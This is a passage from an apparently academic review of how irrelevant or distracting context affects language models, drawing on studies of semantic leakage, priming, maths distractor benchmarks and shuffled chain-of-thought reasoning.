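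However, a base model predicts text, not the gender of real passers-by. Writers who mention a cosmetics store may well be writing about a woman, even if she only walks past it. If so, "She" is a more likely next word, and the model has learned something true about writing. Researchers could check by counting which pronouns follow such sentences in the training text. The result would matter less to a user who asks about a real passer-by, since a pattern in writing is poor evidence about that person.

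Neither team asked people to complete the prompts given to the models. The two people in the first study only compared finished completions. It is therefore unknown how often a person who had just read about Henry's koalas would say that Michael has a leafy diet. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Digutsch and Kosinski as evidence that word meanings prime models at least as much as people, but the 2023 paper did not use these prompts.

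### Secret words

When a prompt forbids the use of a word, it is hardest to defend the word's influence by arguing that it must matter because someone mentioned it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The secret word never appeared in a story. A second model, usually another copy of the writer, then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word.

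Random guesses would have been right half the time. The guesses were right 79% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the secret was "violin", Sonnet wrote about "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". GPT-5.4 scored 42%, significantly below chance, so its secrets also affected either its stories or its guesses, but in the opposite direction.

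Telling the models to avoid every associated theme pushed most models' stories so conspicuously far from the secret word that guesses fell well below chance. To hide the word "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and then drives at over ninety miles an hour. In contrast, *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to avoid a concept wrote text closer to it than text from models that had never read about it. The instructions and measures differed, which may explain the disagreement.

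A secret differs somewhat from an irrelevant detail, though. The word must have some influence on the model's processing for the model to obey the instruction, and the instruction itself makes the word prominent. Neither is true of koalas in a sentence about Henry.

### Priming experiments on models

Psychologists detect priming through response times, but a model takes about as long to process an easy word as a hard one. Researchers therefore measure how probable the model finds a word. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, did this with BERT, an early model that fills in a missing word. Before a sentence such as "I want to become a ___", they placed either a related word, "airplane", or an unrelated one, "table", and measured the probability of "pilot". Their measure of priming was

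$$
F = \log_2 P(\text{pilot} \mid \text{airplane}) - \log_2 P(\text{pilot} \mid \text{table})
$$

with the sentence itself the same in both cases. A value of 1 means that the related word doubled the probability. Since both versions begin with an extra word, the comparison isolates relatedness better than Leak-Rate, whose control prompts often just leave a sentence out.

Misra and colleagues found priming in BERT mainly in sentences that gave few clues to the missing word. When a sentence gave many clues, a related word before it often made the missing word less likely. For example, BERT gave "bacon" a 78% chance of completing "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast" when the sentence followed "meteorite", but at most 3% when it followed "pork".

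In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) put misleading words before statements for BERT to complete. BERT correctly completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but it completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". They tested only facts that the model had got right without the extra word. In the largest group, of about 7,000 facts, the model was wrong 22% of the time after a random word and 60% of the time after a tempting wrong answer. Putting 20 neutral sentences between the wrong answer and the statement reduced the 60% to 41%.

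Kassner and Schütze assume that people would ignore the extra word, but they did not test this. The extra word was also the wrong answer, so the model may have copied it without using related meanings.

Later experiments with GPT models gave less stable results. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) asked GPT-3 whether widely spaced letters could form a word. For four-letter words, a related word raised the model's average confidence in the right answer from 0.56 to 0.76 when the prompt stated that the related word was a word, and from 0.78 to 0.85 when the related word appeared as the reply to a request for an arbitrary word. The related word did not help when it was placed before the question without an introduction, though people in priming experiments don't need one.

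Colombi and Strapparava, in *Semantic Priming in GPT* (2025), tested GPT-4o mini with 250 target words. They could see only the model's most likely answers, so they could not recover a probability in 40% of trials. They found priming in the 127 pairs with complete data but no significant effect after estimating the missing values. Many words were probably missing because the model gave them low probabilities, so the remaining words do not represent them well, and neither analysis is fully convincing.

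### Repeated words

People also respond faster to a word the second time they see it. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) tested this effect, called repetition priming, in people and in 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the main task, the models classified 182 nouns, such as "tiger" and "bus", as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. Forty people did the same task with ten of the nouns.

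| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition | helped in all 7 | helped in most, hurt in 2 of 8 | helped |
| Effect of a longer gap | none | smaller benefit in most | smaller benefit |
| With earlier answers hidden | small benefit | harm in most | not tested |

In every base model, the odds of the right answer were at least 150 times as high at the fourth appearance as at the first. People's average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds. In a second task, models and 38 other people filled in the last word of a sentence. The contrasts were similar, although repetition helped every model in this task.

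Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically and that instruction-tuned models do so in a controlled way. This is close to Neely's distinction between automatic priming and expectation. But the prompt also included the models' earlier answers, so when "tiger" came up again, a model could copy the answer "living" from the first time.

To check whether the models were looking up the earlier answers, the researchers replaced those answers with dots. In base models, repeating a word then only roughly doubled the odds of the right answer, so looking up the answer explains most of the original effect. Only the remainder resembles the way "bread" helps people recognise "butter". In seven of the eight instruction-tuned models, when the earlier answer was hidden, the right answer was less likely after a repeated word than after the word's first appearance.

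They also disabled the ten attention heads most linked to the effect. This cut the benefit in the base version of Llama 3 from 6.89 to 2.62 on a logarithmic scale, while disabling random heads cut it only to 6.12. In the instruction-tuned version, the benefit barely changed. So base models rely on components that attend to the earlier occurrence, although this result too fits a model that looks up its previous answer.

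Instruction tuning thus weakened repetition priming but increased semantic leakage in the Llama models that Gonen and colleagues tested. A single trait, suggestibility, would not produce both results. The results make more sense if leakage depends partly on a preference for specific answers, since that preference plays no role in deciding whether a tiger is alive.

Priming can also affect grammar. Pucci and colleagues had base models finish sentences after reading either "The woman gave the man the book" or "The woman gave the book to the man". The models tended to reuse the structure they had just read, and they did so more when the new sentence repeated a noun from the old one.

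### Numbers before a dinner party

The irrelevant material can also be a set of worked examples. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (Abram, 2026), a model read five exchanges in which someone asked for a number and got one. It then had to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. Some sets of exchanges used random numbers, some used lucky numbers and some used number codes that neo-Nazis use. Abram ran each set 100 times on three Claude models and counted guests from "dark" categories, such as villains and dictators.

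The numbers had no visible effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models. Sonnet 4.6 changed most, and after the neo-Nazi codes it occasionally produced a guest list of only Nazi leaders. The shift in Opus 4.6 was two to four times smaller than in Sonnet. Abram suggests that Haiku lacks the cultural associations needed for the effect, but did not test whether it recognises the codes.

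The Nazi guest lists are the most striking result but not the clearest case of priming, because someone who recognised all five codes could reasonably infer what kind of party the user had in mind. In one response, the model listed the guests, then identified the numbers as hate symbols and refused to continue.

The lucky numbers are more informative because they give no reason to invite villains, yet they also made Sonnet's lists darker. Random numbers did too, which suggests that part of the effect comes from simply having odd examples in the prompt. When nonsense words replaced the numbers, Sonnet abandoned the party task and wrote more nonsense in about 40% of responses. Isolating the effect of meaning would require comparing each set with the random numbers, but Abram mainly compares them with a prompt that has no examples.

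"Dark" is also a broad label, since it covers Napoleon, Julius Caesar and Marie Antoinette, who are plausible guests at any imaginary dinner. The experiment used only one task and one company's models, so it cannot show that larger models are generally easier to sway.

### What an open-ended answer can reveal

A stray word's influence depends heavily on how much freedom the task gives the model. Holtzman and West repeated their secret-word test with other kinds of writing, and the table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

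| Model | Stories | Essays | Short jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 71 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78 | 53 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78 | 51 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71 | 45 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 50 | 50 |

The jokes revealed nothing about the secrets because the models told so few different ones. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Only Llama's essays revealed the secret, even though the essays were nearly as long as the stories and the models could choose their own topics. Holtzman and West attribute this to the essay's rigid structure of an introduction, three arguments and a conclusion. BERT's priming also weakened when the rest of the sentence narrowed down the missing word. A high Leak-Rate is therefore a poor predictor of how the same model would handle a distractor in a problem with one correct answer.

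An open-ended completion can show that a model links two concepts strongly enough to affect which of many acceptable answers it gives, but not that the model failed at inference. Nothing in the prompt determines what Michael likes to eat, and "pizza" doesn't follow from the control prompt any more than "eucalyptus leaves" follows from Henry's koalas. The model presumably writes "pizza" through association too, because it is a common favourite.

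Researchers could easily extend these experiments by asking the same model, in a separate prompt, whether Henry's love of koalas is evidence about Michael's diet. If it answers "no" but still completes the sentence with "eucalyptus leaves", it can identify the detail as irrelevant when asked but doesn't exclude it when completing the sentence. If it answers "yes", it gives the wrong answer about relevance even when asked directly.

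## Irrelevant sentences in maths problems and long contexts

An irrelevant detail in a maths problem can lead to a wrong answer. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a problem in which Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the solver must find Jessica's age now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The paper then adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. The answer is still 24, because the original sentences already determine it.

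A model might get the longer version wrong because of association, a reasonable guess that the questioner meant the extra sentence to be used, or limited attention that makes it lose track of the problem in a longer text.

If association is the cause, accuracy should fall further as the added material becomes more closely related to the problem. If the model is guessing which information is relevant, a warning that some of it may be irrelevant should help. If the cause is limited attention, even random text should reduce accuracy. The first two explanations are hard to separate, though, because a sentence closely related to a problem also looks more relevant to it.

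### One added sentence

Shi and colleagues chose 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school maths problems, each solvable by at least one of their prompting methods. They generated 58,052 variants, each with one irrelevant sentence added, and called the collection GSM-IC. Some of the added sentences were on the problem's topic and others were about something else, such as a person's shoe size. The researchers also varied whether the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the numbers in the original problem. They tested Codex and GPT-3.5, both long out of date.

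Of the problems a method had originally solved, it solved at most 18% consistently across all kinds of added sentence. This measure is strict, because a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 40 variants would solve all 40 only 13% of the time. The models could also usually find the right solution within 20 attempts, with at least one correct attempt for up to 99.7% of the problems.

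The size of the number in the added sentence made no notable difference, but the overlap between the sentence's wording and the problem's did. That fits association, but a sentence about Jeanne's neighbour also looks more relevant to a problem about Jeanne than one about a stranger does. The effect of instructions is more informative, because accuracy improved when the prompt included "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", even though the problem and the added sentence stayed the same. Some of the errors therefore depended on how the model interpreted its task, although an instruction might also help a model resist an association.

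Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems, so distraction doesn't set models apart from people either.

### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, drew the much stronger conclusion from similar experiments that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. In a variant called NoOp, they added a clause that seemed relevant but had no effect on the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Showing the models several solved examples of the same question did not fix the problem.

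Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison between original and new versions for 20 of the models, all with public weights. Nineteen did worse on the new versions, and the average fall was 5.3 percentage points. The fall was statistically significant in eight models after allowing for differences in difficulty between problems, but only in phi-2 after also correcting for the number of models tested.

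The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. When Długosz and colleagues took this into account, the fall was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

The other models may still have been affected. Each model's original score comes from only 100 problems, so a real fall of five points could easily fail to reach significance. It would also be surprising for 19 of 20 models to score lower if the new versions were no harder, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because every model answered the same problems. There is probably still a small, general fall after the re-evaluation. But it could be caused by larger numbers in the new versions, or by models having seen the original problems in training, so it is weak evidence that models cannot reason.

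Długosz and colleagues did not test irrelevant clauses, so their findings do not affect the NoOp result. But that result has another weakness as evidence, because a model might work the extra clause into its calculation either by copying familiar solutions or by reasoning carefully from the mistaken assumption that the clause matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves suggest that training problems contained only necessary information. Training on such problems could well teach a model to treat every detail as relevant.

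### A tempting clause compared with filler

An irrelevant clause adds length, numbers and meaning to a problem at once. Qu and Gomes (2026) separated these effects in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the NoOp problems, so Qu and Gomes made their own. They had Claude Opus 4.7 suggest three clauses for each template and chose one that was irrelevant but tempting.

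They also wrote two kinds of filler. The first had the same length and numbers as the tempting clause but used the numbers in a harmless description, and the second had no digits. In a problem about an apple harvest, the tempting clause might be that 5 of the apples were smaller than average. The first kind of filler might mention a gate with the number 5 painted on it, and the second a gate with flowers painted on it.

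The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each addition when the models wrote a chain of thought. The last column is for a clause that added a necessary step to the calculation.

| Model | Digit-free filler | Filler with numbers | Tempting clause | Necessary extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 | 4.0 |

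The digit-free filler did almost no harm, so a small increase in length doesn't explain the errors. Filler containing numbers did some harm, but the tempting clause did at least three times as much as filler with the same numbers and length, so the difference must come from the clause's meaning. (The paper's appendix describes this filler's effect for Llama as about half that of the tempting clause, but its own figures show less than a third.) The models also did better when a problem needed an extra step than when it included a clause they should have ignored, so the difficulty of a longer calculation doesn't explain the result.

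Numbered filler did more harm relative to the tempting clause when the models answered directly. Llama's accuracy without written reasoning was only 24.1%, and it fell by 6.7 points with the filler and 10.1 points with the clause. The filler therefore did about two thirds as much harm as the clause, compared with less than a third when Llama wrote out its reasoning. The other two models showed a similar change. Writing out the steps may help a model keep unrelated numbers out of the calculation, but it doesn't help much if the model has already treated the clause as part of the problem.

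### Where the calculation goes wrong

Qu and Gomes then looked for this decision inside Llama 3.3. They describe its processing in four stages, which they illustrate with a GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The task is to work out how much she makes.

1. The model strips away details such as Janet and the ducks but keeps the relationships between the quantities.
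2. It plans the operations, which here means subtracting two quantities from the total and multiplying the remainder by the price.
3. It puts in the numbers, giving $(16 - 3 - 4) \times 2$.
4. It calculates the answer, 18.

In Llama's 80 layers, these stages end at about layers 22, 36, 40 and 80. Simple classifiers trained on the activations support most of these boundaries. At the position just before the answer, they could identify the names in the story only up to layer 22, and the problem's numbers only from layer 40. Planning was harder to detect because a problem can have many equivalent plans, so Qu and Gomes relied on activation patching, the method described earlier for finding a syllogism circuit.

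They took problems that the model solved with the numbered filler but got wrong with the tempting clause. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations for the problem's text with those from the filler version. Up to layer 22, this had the full effect on the answer, but by layer 36 it had almost none. By then the model had formed the wrong plan, before putting in the numbers. In the apple problem, it would have decided to subtract the smaller apples, rather than confused 5 with another number.

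The researchers also identified 134 attention heads that pushed the model away from using the tempting clause, and doubled their output on problems the model had got wrong. The model then solved 51% of them, compared with 19% when the researchers doubled the output of random heads from other layers. But doubling the output of heads that pushed *towards* the clause also helped the model, which solved 33%, and removing those heads ruined its performance on ordinary problems. Those heads seem to help plan calculations in general, rather than simply distracting the model.

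This evidence counts against the idea that the models only copied familiar solutions. By the thin definition of inference used here, a model that plans a calculation from the problem's statements is inferring, even if it includes one statement too many. But the evidence does not rule out association as the reason the models included the clause. The word "smaller" might prompt them to subtract because it often appears in maths problems that involve subtraction. An experimenter could test this with a clause that also singles out some of the apples but has no such association, such as "five of them came from the tree by the gate".

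Distractors can also cause errors after a model has planned its solution. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built problems from explicit networks of quantities, which let them control exactly where they added distractors. The distractors made models choose the wrong steps and made their arithmetic less accurate. Mistaking a distractor for a premise explains the wrong steps better than it explains the arithmetic errors, which look more like a limit of attention.

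### Whether the clause was really irrelevant

As with semantic leakage, one could defend the models by arguing that people usually mention things for a reason. Suppose a grower picks 40 apples, 5 of them rotten, and someone asks how many apples the grower has. The literal answer is 40, but 35 could be a reasonable reply if the questioner wanted to know how many were edible.

This defence works only if the clause could change what the question means. Nothing about Claire's father could change Jessica's age, since the other sentences already fix it at 24. By working through the problem, a listener who expected the sentence to matter should have found that it didn't. Qu and Gomes's tempting clauses are an intermediate case. They chose clauses that did not affect the official solution, but a clause has to suggest some other calculation to be tempting.

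Warning models about irrelevant information has had mixed results. Telling Codex and GPT-3.5 that they could ignore it helped, which is what we would expect if their errors came from wrongly guessing that the information was relevant. But Mirzadeh and colleagues found that newer models still struggled with NoOp problems after seeing examples with similar irrelevant information, even though those examples should have made it clear that some details did not matter. Either the models failed to learn this from the examples, or something besides their expectations was causing the errors.

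Models also seem to trust faulty problems too much. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, gave four models problems that rested on an impossible premise. Three of them pointed out the impossibility or declined to answer only 7% to 8% of the time, and otherwise usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. If they had been thinking carefully about what the questioner meant, they should have considered that the question might be faulty. It seems more likely that they had learned a general habit of using whatever a maths problem provides.

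Human answers to the same problems would make this defence of the models easier to judge. If most people also subtract the smaller apples, the answer key is too strict. If most people don't, the models are misjudging relevance, even if their starting assumption is reasonable.

### Random documents and near misses

In ordinary use, irrelevant material is often much longer than a sentence. It may be a document from a search or an earlier conversation. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models on NoisyBench, their collection of 11 sets of problems. Each problem appeared alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives some of Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores.

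| Test | Alone | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition maths) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| MultihopRAG (questions about several documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| TauBench Retail (customer service with tools) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
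| Average of all 11 tests | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

The harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst results, fell by 9.0%, 19.6% and 38.3%. The ordinary means fell by about 8%, 16% and 29%. The gap is wider for the paper's most striking figure, an 80.6% fall for a small DeepSeek model given hard negatives. That model's ordinary mean fell by about 45%.

Lee and colleagues also write that random distractors are enough to make models misaligned, citing results for Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Gemini's score fell to 60.5 and DeepSeek's fell from 93.0 to 33.7, but the paper's table lists both results under hard negatives. With random documents, Gemini scored 90.0 and DeepSeek scored 87.0, so unrelated text had some effect on their answers, but far less than Lee and colleagues suggest.

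The harm from random documents has little to do with relatedness. A 12-point fall on science questions is hard to explain by association with a random document, and a model could hardly build a sensible answer around one. Limited attention is a more natural explanation. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports a similar but much smaller effect on factual questions. In all but one model, irrelevant sentences and even random tokens slightly lowered the correct answer's score.

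Related text sometimes helped in those experiments. When Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top answers included "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that the main language of Russia is Russian came first, its top answers included "Spanish". This is associative influence that happened to improve the answer, though the added sentence may also have made it clearer that the prompt called for a literal answer.

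The effect of hard negatives depended on the task. On competition maths, they hurt Gemini no more than random documents did, but on MultihopRAG they cut its score by more than half. In a task that requires finding facts in documents, a passage that resembles the question can look like evidence. If the passage supports a wrong answer and the model relies on it, the error comes from misleading evidence rather than priming by irrelevant words. Lee and colleagues removed passages that helped with the answer, but the remaining ones weren't necessarily neutral.

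They also found that as a distractor became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and models wrote longer chains of thought. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning. The models may have used the extra text to check whether the distractor mattered, which fits a misjudgment of relevance better than automatic association. Lee and colleagues warn that more reasoning often worsens performance when distractors are present, but a confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors.

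Attention measurements have the same problem. On simple arithmetic problems with distractors, Qwen3-4B paid more attention to the distractor when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The extra attention could have caused the errors, but a model that had already mistaken the distractor for a premise would also attend to it more.

### Training models to ignore distractors

Yang and colleagues found that training on problems with strong distractors improved accuracy, including on problems unlike those in training. Lee and colleagues tried several remedies and had the most success with Rationale-Aware Reward. In this method, the model being trained receives one reward for a correct answer and another for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A separate model compares the marked part with the information the trained model should have found.

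With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when training rewarded only correct answers, and to 33.4 with the additional reward. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the scores were 41.6, 42.3 and 44.4. The paper reports a much bigger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but this appears to be a mistake because the 11 scores in that row have a harmonic mean of only 44.6.

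A different prompt, meant to help models find information in long contexts, raised Qwen3-4B's score with hard negatives by only 0.4 points, from 24.6 to 25.0. A lack of instructions to be selective therefore probably doesn't fully explain the model's difficulty. The extra reward trains the model to choose what to use, but for both Qwen models it added only about two points over rewarding correct answers alone.

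### Models that ignore distractors

Some models are much harder to distract. Golsefid added irrelevant but plausible sentences to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, at five levels of severity. A model "collapsed" if its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. Only GPT-4o mini collapsed, and it did so at the mildest level. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the reasoning model o4-mini and Phi-4-mini did not, although Phi-4-mini had solved only 72% of the original problems, compared with 89% for GPT-4o mini. However, Golsefid used only sentences that a language model had classified as irrelevant, which may have excluded some of the most distracting ones.

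*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) compared the effect of distractors with the effect of removing familiar facts. Its questions require linking facts from several documents, such as who founded the company that distributed a particular film. Gemini-2.5-Pro answered 59.1% exactly right. When the researchers replaced the facts with fictional ones, so that the model could not rely on facts from its training, its score fell about eight points to 50.9%. They then added passages that supported plausible but wrong chains of facts, and the score fell about three more points to 47.7%, or about seven to 44.3% according to another table in the paper. The drop from using fictional facts resembles the content effects in syllogisms.

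The strongest models in these studies, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and o4-mini, date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how often the frontier models of late 2026 are distracted. The comparison of tempting clauses with filler would still work on any model.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) used distractors with almost no meaning. It gave sixteen open-weight models rules of the form "if X then Y", with random strings in place of X and Y. Four rules led from a given fact to the conclusion in question, and up to 128 others were irrelevant. Familiar associations could not help or hurt much, and little suggested that the extra rules mattered, so the test mainly measured attention.

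At least six models made no mistakes with 128 irrelevant rules. Three others fell to 80% accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% with only 64 irrelevant rules. Each figure comes from about 20 problems, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%.

The correct answer to all these problems was "True", so a model that ignored the rules and always answered "True" would also have had a perfect score. In another part of the benchmark, Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven instruction-tuned models almost never answered "Indeterminate" and usually answered "True". The reasoning model gpt-oss 20B answered "Indeterminate" in 29 of 40 cases, so its perfect score with 128 distractors is better evidence that it followed the chain. Deleting one of the four necessary rules would be a more direct test,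 because a model following the chain should then stop answering "True".

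## Shuffled reasoning text and recalled facts

The distractors in the previous experiments came from outside the model, but a model also adds to its own context when it writes a chain of thought. This text might help it by association as well as by inference. In one set of experiments from 2026, reasoning text still helped after researchers shuffled all its words. In another, a short list of related facts gave much of the benefit of a full chain of thought.

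### Shuffling a finished chain of thought

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write a chain of thought for each question, then gave the text, intact or shuffled, to a reader model that had to answer the question. They tested eight pairings of writer and reader, labelled A to H, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Some pairings used the same model in both roles.

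Shuffling the sentences keeps each one whole but loses the order of the argument, while shuffling the words keeps only the vocabulary. Intermediate conditions shuffle blocks of $n$ consecutive words, so most words keep a few of their neighbours. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and for another on MATH-Hard, which contains difficult maths problems with open-ended answers.

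| Reasoning text given to the reader | MMLU-Pro, pairing D | MATH-Hard, pairing H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 7.3 |
| Shuffled words | 69.6 | 28.3 |
| Shuffled three-word blocks | 78.3 | 43.7 |
| Shuffled five-word blocks | 81.3 | 58.0 |
| Shuffled sentences | 83.5 | 79.7 |
| Intact | 84.2 | 76.7 |

To measure how much the short blocks restore, Wang and Wei define gap recovery as

$$GR(n) = \frac{A_n - A_{\text{words}}}{A_{\text{sentences}} - A_{\text{words}}}$$

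where $A_n$ is accuracy with blocks of $n$ words, and the other two terms are accuracy with shuffled words and shuffled sentences. For pairing D on MMLU-Pro,

$$GR(3) = \frac{78.3 - 69.6}{83.5 - 69.6} = \frac{8.7}{13.9} \approx 0.63$$

Keeping words in groups of three therefore recovered 63% of the accuracy that the reader lost when the words within sentences were shuffled. The formula does not measure how much the shuffled words had already helped. Intact text raised accuracy by 34.3 points over no text, and shuffled words alone raised it by 19.7 points, or 57% of the full benefit.

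Shuffled words recovered much less on MATH-Hard. For pairing H, they recovered 21.0 of a possible 69.4 points, or 30%. Gap recovery was 0.30 with three-word blocks and first exceeded one half with five-word blocks. Sentence order still made no measurable difference, since the reader's slightly higher score with shuffled sentences is within the margin of error.

The two columns differ in their models as well as their questions. Pairing D got 41% of the full benefit from shuffled words on MATH-Hard, and pairing H also got 41% on MMLU-Pro. So the fall from 57% to 30% comes partly from the maths and partly from the models. Wang and Wei suggest that maths needs longer blocks because the useful evidence may combine quantities, operators and intermediate expressions.

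### Copying, keywords and topic

A reader could do well on shuffled text just by finding a sentence such as "therefore the answer is C". Wang and Wei removed all such sentences, which made up about 3% to 11% of the words. On three multiple-choice tests, accuracy stayed the same or fell by about half a point. Accuracy also declined steadily as they cut more from the end of each text. If the useful part had been a closing summary, accuracy should have dropped sharply once the summary was gone.

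The reader might also choose whichever option shares the most words with the text. Removing words that came from the correct option hurt performance only slightly. Replacing them with words from a wrong option hurt it more, but the reader then chose that option only 6% to 8% of the time, so it must still have used the rest of the text to reject that option.

Another control gave the reader Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of about the same length as the reasoning, which produced almost no gain. The last control shuffled the question and left the reasoning alone. Readers then needed much longer blocks to recover, so the models' tolerance of shuffling does not extend to all text. Reasoning text may survive shuffling better because a chain of thought tends to repeat its findings, while a question usually states each relationship only once.

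The Wikipedia result is strong evidence against priming by topic alone. If words about kidneys made answers about kidneys easier to retrieve, a Wikipedia article on kidneys should have helped too. More specific priming is still possible, because a chain of thought names the symptoms or quantities that favour one option, and the article might not. A closer comparison would use reasoning that argues for a wrong option using much the same words.

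### Neighbouring words or short statements

Wang and Wei call their explanation local co-occurrence activation. They propose that a finished chain of thought helps a reader mainly through its words and the small groups they appear in, and that the overall progression of the argument contributes little.

They looked for this process inside the reader with activation patching. They ran the reader on shuffled words, then replaced its activations at one layer with those from the three-word blocks. In layers 4 to 12, this recovered most of the difference in how strongly the reader preferred the right answer, but much less in later layers. The second and third words of each block mattered more than the first. This makes sense because the model reads from left to right, so only the later words can draw on a neighbour from the original text.

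Wang and Wei also marked the words in each text that overlapped with the question or the correct option. On MMLU-Pro and MedQA, a medical test, 64% to 70% of this overlap was in stretches of three words or fewer. The overlap was more spread out on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning.

These measurements could come from a model that responds to associated words, but they fit equally well with one that uses the meaning of short statements. "Heat raises pressure" is only three words long, and a model could infer the answer from several statements like it. Inference is also possible when the sentences come in any order, since the argument about cheap cigarettes is just as valid if its second premise comes first.

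An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing "heat raises pressure" to "pressure raises heat". The same three words would still co-occur, but the statement would be different. If such changes altered the reader's answers, the reader must have been using what the blocks stated.

### Reading a solution and writing one

Finished reasoning also contains results that the writer had to obtain somehow. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, reproduce a model's solution to a problem from AIME 2025, a maths competition. The task is to find every number base $b$ above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97, and add these bases up. In base $b$ the two numerals mean $b+7$ and $9b+7$, and

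$$9b + 7 = 9(b+7) - 56$$

so $b+7$ must divide 56. Since $b+7$ is greater than 16, it can only be 28 or 56. The bases are 21 and 49, and the answer is 70.

The model's text gives this answer seven times, so a reader who receives the lines in random order can find "21+49 = 70" without knowing why those numbers are added. But when the model wrote that $b+7$ must be 28 or 56, it had only the problem and its own earlier lines to go on. It might have remembered the solution from training, but it could not have copied the numbers from lines it had not yet written. A reader's tolerance of shuffled text is therefore no evidence that the model wrote the text without inference. Wang and Wei limit their claim to how a fixed text helps a reader.

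In the paper's results, pairings E and H both scored about 28% on MMLU-Pro and 50% on MedQA without reasoning text, so they probably share a reader. With intact text, E scored 62% on MMLU-Pro and 66% on MedQA, while H scored 83% and 92%. If the reader is the same, the difference must come from what the two writers put in the text.

Chen and colleagues tested larger models on their own reasoning and made them answer immediately after reading it, so that they couldn't work the problems out afresh. With no reasoning text, DeepSeek V3.1 got 46% of the AIME problems right when it could write before answering, but none when it had to answer at once. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME and on CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems.

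| Text given to the reader | AIME: OLMo 3.1 | AIME: GPT-OSS | AIME: DeepSeek V3.1 | CodeElo: OLMo 3.1 | CodeElo: GPT-OSS | CodeElo: DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78 | 91 | 89 | 56 | 50 | 63 |
| Shuffled lines | 78 | 91 | 90 | 46 | 43 | 61 |
| Shuffled words | 78 | 62 | 90 | 0 | 31 | 27 |
| None | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 0 |

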